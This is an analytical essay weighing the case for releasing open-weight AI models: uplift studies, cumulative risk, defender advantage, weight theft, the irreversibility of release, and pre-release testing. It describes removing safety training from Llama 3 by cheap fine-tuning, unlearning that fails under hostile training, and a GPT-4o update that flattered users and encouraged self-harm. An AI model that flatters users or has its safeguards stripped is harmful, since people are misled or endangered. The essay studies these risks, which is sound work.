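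So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. On the main measure, the results are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range again included no benefit. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

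All the models in the trial were closed, but their separate safety filters were off, so the results are a reasonable guide to what novices could have done with an open model of similar ability. They are much less informative about newer models or trained biologists. Nobody had modified these models for the task the way Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss, so we would still learn something new from a trial with real people and a maliciously trained model.

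A tester who studies only one model may also miss what people can do by combining several. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes this criticism of pre-release tests and describes a study that let novices use multiple models on computer-based biology tasks. Someone who downloads an open model can also use a closed one for the parts of a project that look innocent.

For Llama 3.1, the later evidence mostly favours Meta. If the stronger models of 2025 helped novices so little in a laboratory, the weaker model of 2024 probably helped them little too. Mowshowitz had reached much the same conclusion in July 2024, when he put the chance that the model was safe enough above 99%. He based that estimate on experience with other models of similar ability, because he didn't think Meta's tests had shown the model was safe enough.

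### How small increases add up

Developers often compare a new open model with the open models people can already download. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and reported that on most biology tests another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, one more source seems to matter little.

The trouble is that the comparison starts afresh with every release. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each new open model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before:

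| Release | Risk compared with the previous release | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 3rd | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 5th | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 7th | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 10th | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |

Suppose ten models are released in turn, each raising the risk by 10%. A rule that blocked any release raising the risk by more than 15% over the previous one would allow all ten, even though the risk would end at about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10). A rule that blocked any release raising the risk more than 50% above the starting level would stop the fifth. Risk can build up under the first rule without any developer acting in bad faith, since each can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than one somebody else has already released.

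Real risk doesn't grow this neatly, because defences may improve between releases and some new models add no risk. But the worry extends beyond critics of openness. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels of danger without any single large jump, and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. NTIA likewise said that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another.

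Zuckerberg's own baseline, a search engine, would show risk building up over many releases better than a comparison with the latest open model would. If "search engine" means the web as it was before chatbots, the baseline stays fixed, and the total increase in risk would be visible after ten releases. But Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its search results. Earlier AI therefore gradually becomes part of the baseline unless testers exclude those answers, as Hong and colleagues tried to do by blocking the control group's access to language models.

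### Safer than closed AI, or safe enough?

Even a fixed baseline leaves open how much added risk is acceptable. Someone has to set a ceiling, and a comparison between open and closed AI doesn't provide one. Two invented cases show the difference, with the numbers standing for expected harm:

| | Closed AI | Open AI | Highest acceptable harm | Is open AI safer than closed? | Is open AI safe enough? |
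|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 | 8 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Case B | 1 | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |

Releasing the model is a mistake in case A, even though Zuckerberg's conclusion is true. In case B, his conclusion is false, but the release may still be reasonable, especially if openness brings large benefits. Mowshowitz's view of Llama 3.1 was close to case B. He expected people to use it for spam and phishing but was still fine with the release.

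Zuckerberg only compares open models with closed ones. That could be enough if AI of a given ability were certain to arrive and spread just as widely either way, because the only choice left would be whether to publish the weights. But a company deciding what to do with a particular model can also wait, give access to selected testers, or decide that the model is too dangerous to offer in any form. NTIA wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models, and to develop thresholds for when it should act.

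OpenAI's "High" level is one such threshold, though OpenAI both set it and judges whether a model has reached it. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach it. A comparison with closed AI would not necessarily rule out releasing them, because closed models reached that level first. In July 2025, the month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High for biology and chemistry.

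## Can stronger defenders keep intentional misuse in check?

Zuckerberg relies on large institutions to contain misuse by using their greater computing power to check bad actors who have similar models.

Defenders can keep intentional misuse in check only if they have more computing power than the attackers and computing power decides the outcome. They also have to notice the attack early enough to respond, and they need a response that works. Zuckerberg discusses only the first condition, having more computing power, which usually holds against a criminal or a small group. Whether the others hold depends on the kind of attack.

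### Meta's own networks

Zuckerberg's evidence comes from Meta's social networks, which are unusually easy to defend. Every post passes through Meta's machines, and the company can delete a post or close an account everywhere at once. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers, and lists this kind of central control among the things that make a defence easier to deploy.

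Mowshowitz objects that Meta can "(somewhat)" protect its networks because it has much better tools than its attackers. Giving everyone similar models would remove part of that advantage. He sees no reason to assume that defenders would win just by running more copies of the same model. Zuckerberg's letter supports this objection because its evidence comes from a contest between unequal systems. Zuckerberg writes that Meta's more robust systems stop attackers who often use smaller ones.

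Even if attackers had equally good models, Meta would still own the platform and have years of records of past abuse. Those advantages might well let it defend Facebook without better models, but few defenders own the place where the attack happens.

Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. A detector for such calls would have to listen to people's conversations, and it would sometimes flag genuine calls. Suppose 10 of every million calls are fake and the detector is right 99% of the time for both fake and genuine calls. It would catch nearly all the fakes, but it would also flag about 10,000 genuine calls. More computing power might make the detector more accurate, but many people would still object to having it listen.

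A detector can also help the people it is meant to catch. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a system for detecting them. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker can do the same in private with any detector whose weights are public, rewriting a message until it passes. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe see a case against releasing detection systems freely, which is a difficulty for a company that wants to publish its defences along with its models.

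They also argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it. A large technology company with many AI researchers probably has the knowledge already or could discover it alone, and someone with no skills can't use it. For published weights, the zone includes people who can run or fine-tune a model but can't afford to train one. Meta already had Llama 3.1, so the release gave its own moderators nothing new. It did help smaller defenders, such as universities and security start-ups, who are in the Goldilocks zone along with many attackers.

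### Finding flaws before attackers do

Zuckerberg's argument fits cyberattacks better. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and a defender who finds one can usually remove it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study how an attacker's expected success changes when attacker and defender both invest more but the ratio between their investments stays fixed. They write this success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*), where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* the defender's. Some earlier scholars had assumed that only the ratio mattered, which would mean that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence needs $6 million to overcome a $2 million one.

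Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and cyberattacks give a different result. When both sides invest little, further investment tends to help the attacker, who can concentrate on gaps in the defence. Once investment is high enough, more of it helps the defender, because few gaps remain. They compare this to a border wall, where walling the whole border is worth much more than twice as much as walling half, because an invader can go around a half-finished wall. France left its Maginot Line of fortifications unfinished along the Belgian border in the 1930s, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

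A much simpler model than theirs shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that one search by an AI model finds each of them with probability *p*. The attacker searches once and the defender searches *k* times. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender missed. If the searches are independent, the chance of a break-in is

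1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*]^10

| Chance that one search finds a given flaw | Break-in chance if both sides search once | Break-in chance if the defender searches ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 26% |
| 20% | 83% | 20% |
| 50% | 94% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 9% | Almost zero |

If the attacker and defender each search for flaws once, better AI helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If the defender can run ten searches, break-ins become rare once the model finds half the flaws in a single search. This roughly matches Zuckerberg's prediction that when both sides have the same model, the side with more computing power wins.

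The example helps his case by assuming that each search is independent, but ten runs of one model will probably miss some of the same flaws. A defender with a better model might find flaws that no number of runs of the shared model would reveal. That possibility supports Mowshowitz's preference for better tools over equal ones.

It also assumes that the defender searches at all and installs every fix immediately. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organisations with outdated security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Suppose a hospital runs the program from the example but never installs fixes. If one search finds half the flaws, an attacker will find a way in 99.9% of the time, no matter how many searches a government or large technology company has run.

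Many likely victims lack computing power, even if the strongest defenders have plenty. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources. He added that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and expected the most authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama to stay in power. Zuckerberg treats governments as defenders, but people living under an authoritarian government may need protection from it.

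*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side has the overall advantage. In its view, "advantage" could refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are, and policymakers should try to help defenders more whichever side has it. That is sensible advice for policymakers, but Zuckerberg's argument depends on defenders coming out ahead overall, because he uses the balance of power as a reason to give attackers the same models.

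### Biological weapons

Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and many computers then install the fix automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with biology, where some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. There is still no vaccine for HIV. They give a similar example from the 1960s, when publishing research on enriching uranium would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not build better bunkers.

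More computing power may not overcome this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told Time that a virus can kill within days, but getting a treatment to people can take years.

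Defenders can also make it harder for an attacker to obtain materials. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both measures could work even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. So few novices completed the laboratory tasks in the trial that there is some reason to think practical obstacles still matter. But these measures depend on regulators and suppliers, so a government could neglect them even if it had a thousand times more chips than the attacker.

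Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for such measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information to distinguish a marketer from a scammer. They would therefore put most defences in places an attack must pass through to reach its victim, such as email filters and web browsers. They call their general approach resilience and prefer it to letting only a few organisations control AI, which they think would create single points of failure.

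This is a better argument for open models than Zuckerberg's, because it doesn't depend on the defender having the same model or more computing power. An email provider can block a scam without knowing which model wrote it. But releasing a model doesn't build any of these defences, so the argument supports a release only to the extent that someone else is building them. The argument is also more persuasive for phishing than for a pandemic. Email providers see millions of scams and can learn from the ones they miss, whereas a single failure to stop an engineered virus could be catastrophic.

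### The time before an ability spreads

Pilz and colleagues describe a different way strong defenders could protect everyone else. As chips and training methods improve, training a model to a given standard gets cheaper, so more people can do it, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements let someone with a fixed budget train a better model, which is the performance effect. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model to classify the pictures in a well-known test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, but by then the biggest spenders could build something much better.

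The biggest spenders therefore usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow later. Pilz and colleagues call this delay the critical period. In that time, a large company could use its model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and governments could prepare other defences. Defenders would have better models than most attackers, whereas Zuckerberg wants everyone to have similar ones.

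They do partly agree with him about what would happen if models reached a ceiling beyond which further improvements made little practical difference. Large companies would lose most of their lead in quality but could still run many more copies than an attacker. Even then, they say, the outcome would depend on whether the particular ability favoured attack or defence.

Their figures give a rough idea of how long the critical period might last if nobody published weights. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of training an equivalent model about every six and a half months. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, and at that rate someone with $1 million could train an equivalent after about three and a half years. Language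 models may have followed a different trend, so this is only an illustration. Publishing the weights makes the model available immediately, even to people who could never have trained it themselves.

The wait is much shorter than three and a half years because several companies publish the weights of strong models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. It found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or about 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

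The delay seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AISI put it at 4 to 7 months on its cyber tasks, but warned against generalising from those results. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a delay of 6 to 7 months on its own cyber index. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These averages depend on how researchers test the models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the four-month lag would be closer to eight. According to the newsletter Interconnects, such indexes also run coding tests in simple, standardised setups rather than in the software that developers train their models to use. So they may not show what a skilled attacker could do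 with an open model.

### What defenders could do in a few months

Software defenders can do a lot in a few months, as the quick repair of Heartbleed showed. If the developer of a leading closed model let OpenSSL's programmers use it, they could probably find and fix many flaws in their code before an open model could find them. But a hospital that relies on old equipment might need years to replace it. A few months would also rarely be enough to develop a vaccine, or to pass a law on DNA screening and get suppliers to comply.

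Defenders may not get to use the whole delay. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not find every dangerous ability before many people are using the model. If the delay is four months, and it takes one month to recognise the danger and another to give defenders access, defenders have two months left. Developers can gain time by testing a model and sharing it with trusted defenders before launch.

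They also think governments may have to pay for defences that companies have no reason to build. A system that protects a sensitive network may need permission to act without waiting for a person, which brings risks. A system that protects people from manipulation may have to read their private messages. Governments could easily spend the entire critical period debating these questions, so they would have to settle most of them in advance.

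Relying on this delay also has a drawback, because the company that holds the best model decides which defenders may use it. It may choose banks and large software firms and overlook a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Zuckerberg's approach is clearly better in this respect, because open weights would be available to that volunteer, though also to every attacker.

But a critical period exists only if someone holds back the best models. Zuckerberg wanted open models to be as good as the leading closed ones. If he had succeeded, attackers and defenders would have received each new ability on the same day.

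### Would China steal the models anyway?

For China, Zuckerberg relies instead on his claim that its spies would get closed models anyway, because a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal.

He is right that the model fits on a thumb drive. At two bytes each, Llama's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, and anyone can buy a one-terabyte drive. But a spy has to reach the machines that hold the weights and get a copy out unnoticed. Sending 810 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 1.8 hours. If the company limited those machines to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take seven and a half days. The machines could still send about 300 text answers a second, assuming roughly 700 words each.

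Lennart Heim, one of the three researchers who described the critical period, made a similar point in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He supported the release of Llama 405B but disagreed with Zuckerberg about theft, saying that companies can protect weights more easily than code or research ideas because the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes.

Heim also mentioned *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report on this by his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identified 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights, including bribing its staff and breaking into its network. It also set out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND thought that reaching this level would require much more investment over the coming years. So Zuckerberg had good reason to call most technology companies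 insecure, but RAND's answer was to improve their security.

Heim argued that even if China did steal a model, it would keep the model hidden in order to exploit it, whereas a public release would give it to everyone, including criminals and terrorist groups that could never have stolen it themselves.

We can write this as a small sum. Let *q* be the chance that a hostile state steals a closed model. Let *s* be the harm to expect if that state has the model, and *o* the harm to expect from everyone else who would misuse it after a release. Releasing the model then adds

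(1 − *q*)*s* + *o*

Suppose *s* is 50, *o* is 20 and theft is 90% likely. The release adds 5 from the hostile state and 20 from everyone else. If theft is certain, the release still adds 20. Zuckerberg's argument about espionage can reduce the first term to zero, but it doesn't affect the second. For that, he relies on the balance of power. The sum also leaves out time. A state that needs a year to steal a model gets it a year later than it would after a release.

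Miotti told Time more bluntly that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free." If China will have the model anyway, a release also gives it to start-ups, universities and allies, which Miotti's objection leaves out. Zuckerberg thinks the benefits to them are worth having. They may be, but he would have to weigh them against the harm from everyone else who downloads the model.

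Others doubted that theft was so certain. In another post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Arthur Breitman said that China had failed to steal or copy several important military technologies, such as nuclear submarine propellers, but he had no doubt that it could build a model like Llama 3.1 on its own. Mowshowitz added that if nobody can keep a model secret, a dangerous one will fall into the wrong hands soon after someone builds it. That would be a reason to prevent anyone from building such models, an option Zuckerberg never considers.

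In the best-known report of Chinese military interest in Llama, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into a military tool called ChatBIT. The case involved no theft. Meta's rules prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised, but it had no way to prevent it. It is unclear whether the tool helped the Chinese army. Joelle Pineau of Meta doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because they had trained the tool on only 100,000 military dialogue records.

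### China's own open models

In 2024, both sides talked as though American companies would supply the powerful open models and China would receive them. Zuckerberg considered openness an American strength. Mowshowitz worried that the largest effect of Llama 3.1 would be to help America's rivals.

By 2026, Chinese companies were publishing the leading open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot, was released in April and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. The closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

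This weakens Zuckerberg's case. The start-ups and universities he worried about can now download strong models from China even if every American company keeps its own closed. Openness also hasn't kept America ahead in open models. In August 2026 he called for removing "hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete", as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported.

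His critics have a problem too, because an American company that withholds a model no better than GLM-5.3 keeps very little from an attacker, who can download GLM-5.3. Withholding a better model still delays attackers, since open models remain months behind the best closed ones. Secrecy and American limits on selling advanced chips to China may each partly explain that gap. The gap doesn't prove that China has failed to steal the leading models, because a state that had stolen one would probably keep it hidden.

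Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that when researchers publish something risky because someone else soon will, they should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. American developers could try to agree on a common decision, and their government could impose one, but neither can decide for Moonshot or Z.ai. If the leading open models keep coming from China, Chinese companies will largely determine how many months defenders have to prepare.

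## What follows from the fact that a release cannot be undone?

Once Z.ai publishes a model's weights, it has no more control over the copies than Meta has over copies of Llama. A company can open a closed model at any time, but to close an open one it would have to find and delete every copy, including those on private computers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional". They work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, an organisation that promotes AI safety, and they make this point even though they see large benefits in openness.

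### What a developer can do after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss had the same faults, OpenAI could publish a better version but would have no reliable way to stop people using the old one.

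| Response | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Stops running it, and everyone loses access | Takes down its own copy and asks hosting sites to do the same; private copies remain |
| Repair it | Replaces the version that everyone uses | Publishes a new version, which each operator may or may not adopt |
| Restrict its use | Adds a filter or switches off a feature | Writes a stricter licence for new copies and relies on people to obey it |
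| Stop one abuser | Closes the account | Has no account to close, but could sue if it identified the person |

The open-weight developer's options still have some use, because most people get models from a few well-known sites and many can't run the largest ones themselves. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights and needs at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), so many of its users will depend on a hosting company. Such a company has a business to protect and would probably take a request from Z.ai seriously. Z.ai's licence also requires some hosting companies above a certain revenue to undergo a security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*.

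None of this would stop an attacker who already has a copy and the hardware to run it. Licence terms also tend to get lost as models spread. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload modified versions to hosting platforms don't reliably keep the original restrictions on use.

A banned user of a closed model can open another account, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. But when a closed developer learns of a jailbreak, it can try to block it for every user at once.

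Meta's inability to recall a released model matters for both of Zuckerberg's categories of harm. Outsiders may discover a serious fault that causes unintentional harm only after thousands of people have the model. Even well-equipped defenders may be unable to stop a certain kind of intentional attack, and by the time this is clear, Meta can't take the model away from the attackers. Zuckerberg could still be right that scrutiny and stronger defenders will usually be enough, but if he is wrong about a particular model, the mistake is much harder to correct.

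He doesn't discuss this in the letter, except to present users' control over their own copies as an advantage.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it doesn't address what anyone could do if a downloaded model got out of control.

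### How long do safeguards last?

A developer that can't recall its model or monitor its use has to rely heavily on the safeguards inside the weights. Jeffrey Ladish's claim that Palisade had shown how to remove these from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50 turns out to be slightly wrong. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, gives Palisade's measurements:

| Model | Time with standard methods | Cost | Fastest time |
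|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 | 1 minute |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 | 30 minutes |

The $0.50 figure is for the smaller model, and modifying the larger one cost $2.50. This correction barely helps Meta's case, since almost anyone who could run the larger model could also afford that. The modified models refused far fewer unsafe requests than the originals and did about as well on ordinary tests. Volkov measured whether they tried to answer, but not whether their harmful answers were any good. His results show that the refusals were easy to remove, but not how dangerous Llama was without them.

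The chip time needed to remove a model's safety training had also fallen, by Volkov's estimate, from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Most attackers wouldn't need to do this themselves, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Within 20 days of Llama 3's release, someone had published a good version of the 70B model without its refusals.

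People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data made models less safe. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records might weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, which would be unintentional harm in Zuckerberg's sense.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back.

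### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. They discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

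They then tested the models with biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge, since researchers don't want to publish a test of weapons knowledge itself. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on these questions and about as well on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, with no hostile intent, didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology either, but it quickly disabled the safeguards added after training.

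This is the best evidence that an open-weight developer can build in a lasting safeguard, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information with a search tool can also read it without the model. Adding a second kind of safeguard made the models worse at using supplied information, but no combination the researchers tried held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

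Ten thousand steps is also not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be harder to obtain. Even the fairly harmless data and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. They don't know how much genuinely dangerous material an attacker would need. Their models were small, and weaker than other open models of the same size, so the result may not hold for a model like Llama 405B.

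The results from larger models are mixed. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues, citing the company's own researchers, report that it didn't work. They also question whether filtering could limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need such similar knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that major developers had begun to use tamper-resistant methods in real releases, but that it was still hard to assess how well these methods would withstand real attackers.

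Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that it didn't reliably make models less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with biology, but can be rude or compliant without special knowledge. If so, filtering could help against some intentional harm, but would do less about the faults that Zuckerberg puts under unintentional harm. Developers can't stop a model from flattering its users or pursuing a goal too far by deleting a particular document from the training data, as they might delete a paper about a virus.

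### Testing before the decision is final

If a closed developer underestimates its model's abilities, it can add restrictions the following week. An open-weight developer's test results from before release have to stay valid for as long as people use the model, and its abilities may grow as other people train it further, connect it to better tools or give it more computing power for each task.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can gain from further training. Z.ai built it on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and improved it only in the later stages of training, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The CyberGym benchmark mainly measures how well a model finds software flaws, while the ExploitBench and ExploitGym benchmarks measure how well it can use those flaws in an attack.

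| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 |

Someone who judged the base model by GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench would have missed more than half of what it could later do. GLM-5.3 also completed 24% more tasks when given six hours of computing time instead of two (adjusted for each model's speed). All of these figures come from Z.ai, which has data and chips that few outsiders could match, so an attacker might not improve the model nearly as much. But Z.ai said the model's hacking abilities had grown faster than the company expected.

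Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that a well-funded attacker could make, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would also set a stricter limit on the abilities of open models, because an ability that is tolerable behind a developer's filters and monitoring may be too dangerous without them. Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that Meta tests its models before release, but he did not write that an irreversible release calls for stricter tests. Meta has since adopted its own release rules.

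Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, followed much of this advice. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it says that refusals are not a durable safeguard for such models. It asked four outside organisations to test its model Inkling before releasing it. It also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models could already give. However, no developer can test its model with tools that people haven't invented yet.

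About a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic reported that the model could find software flaws and build complete attacks, and that its safeguards were weak (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in such findings. Still, this is the outside scrutiny that Zuckerberg promised, and public weights made it easier. But Z.ai couldn't correct the copies people had already downloaded.

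### An illustrative decision

A developer never knows for certain whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the weights is worth 10 if the model is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. Hosting the model while keeping the weights private is worth only 6 if the model is safe, because fewer people can adapt or study it, but −20 if it is dangerous, because the developer can step in before the damage gets much worse.

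| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of open release | Value of hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| 2.2% | About 5.4 | About 5.4 |
| 5% | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| 10% | −11 | 3.4 |

At a 5% chance of danger, open release is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200, or −0.5, and hosting is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 20, or 4.7. The model will probably be safe, in which case the developer will regret keeping it closed. Hosting is still the better choice because the rare bad outcome is so much worse when nobody can undo the release.

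Release wins only if the chance of danger is below about 2.2%. Write *p* for that chance. Release gains 4 points if the model is safe and loses an extra 180 if it is dangerous, so it is better when

*p* / (1 − *p*) < 4 / 180

Mowshowitz estimated that Llama 3.1 had less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, and on that estimate it would pass this test. The threshold rises if other companies have already published similar models, because one more release then does less extra damage. For example, if a dangerous release caused a loss of only 60, the threshold would be about 9%.

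Zuckerberg could object that hosted weights may leak. Suppose a leaked model does as much damage as a released one, a loss of 200 if it is dangerous. At a 5% chance of danger, hosting is then better than release as long as the chance of a leak is below about 58%. That threshold would be higher if the thief kept the model secret, as Heim expected China to do. So a developer can have good reason not to publish even if it expects a substantial risk of theft.

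### The value of permanence

Nobody can recall a released model, which also protects the people who rely on it. A company that hosts a model may withdraw it because it is dangerous, but also because it is expensive to run or a newer one sells better. If a developer leaves a country, a clinic there can keep using a model it has downloaded. Downloaded copies also protect users if a government orders the developer to cut them off, although such an order might sometimes be justified.

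Researchers also benefit, since they can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Thinking Machines argues that people would not have learned how shallow refusals are if they had been unable to study open weights directly. Much of the evidence against Llama's safeguards exists because Meta released Llama. However, Tse and colleagues note that without the training data and code, researchers can repeat tests of the model but not the training that produced it.

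Keeping models closed can do lasting damage too. Thinking Machines worries that without strong open models, expertise will become concentrated in a few companies, and everyone else will be less able to understand or govern AI. If a university group breaks up because it has no good model to study, a release two years later won't bring the group back. A few companies might also use their head start to gain a position that no later release could weaken.

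The calculation should include these drawbacks. If they lowered the value of safe hosted access from 6 to 2, release would be the better choice up to a 4.3% chance of danger instead of 2.2%. Release would still be the more permanent choice, because a developer that regrets keeping a model closed can publish it the next day and lose only the time in between, while one that regrets publishing has no similar remedy.

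### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release is a middle course, in which a developer gives more people access step by step and watches for problems before deciding whether to publish the weights. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). It published smaller versions first and released the full one later that year, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

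Thinking Machines describes several possible stages of release. Selected defenders use the model first to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Some of them can then fine-tune it on the developer's machines, and safety researchers can examine its internals. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. Thinking Machines stands to gain from one of these stages because it sells hosted fine-tuning. But hosted fine-tuning does give users some of the freedom of open weights, and the provider can still cut off anyone who abuses it.

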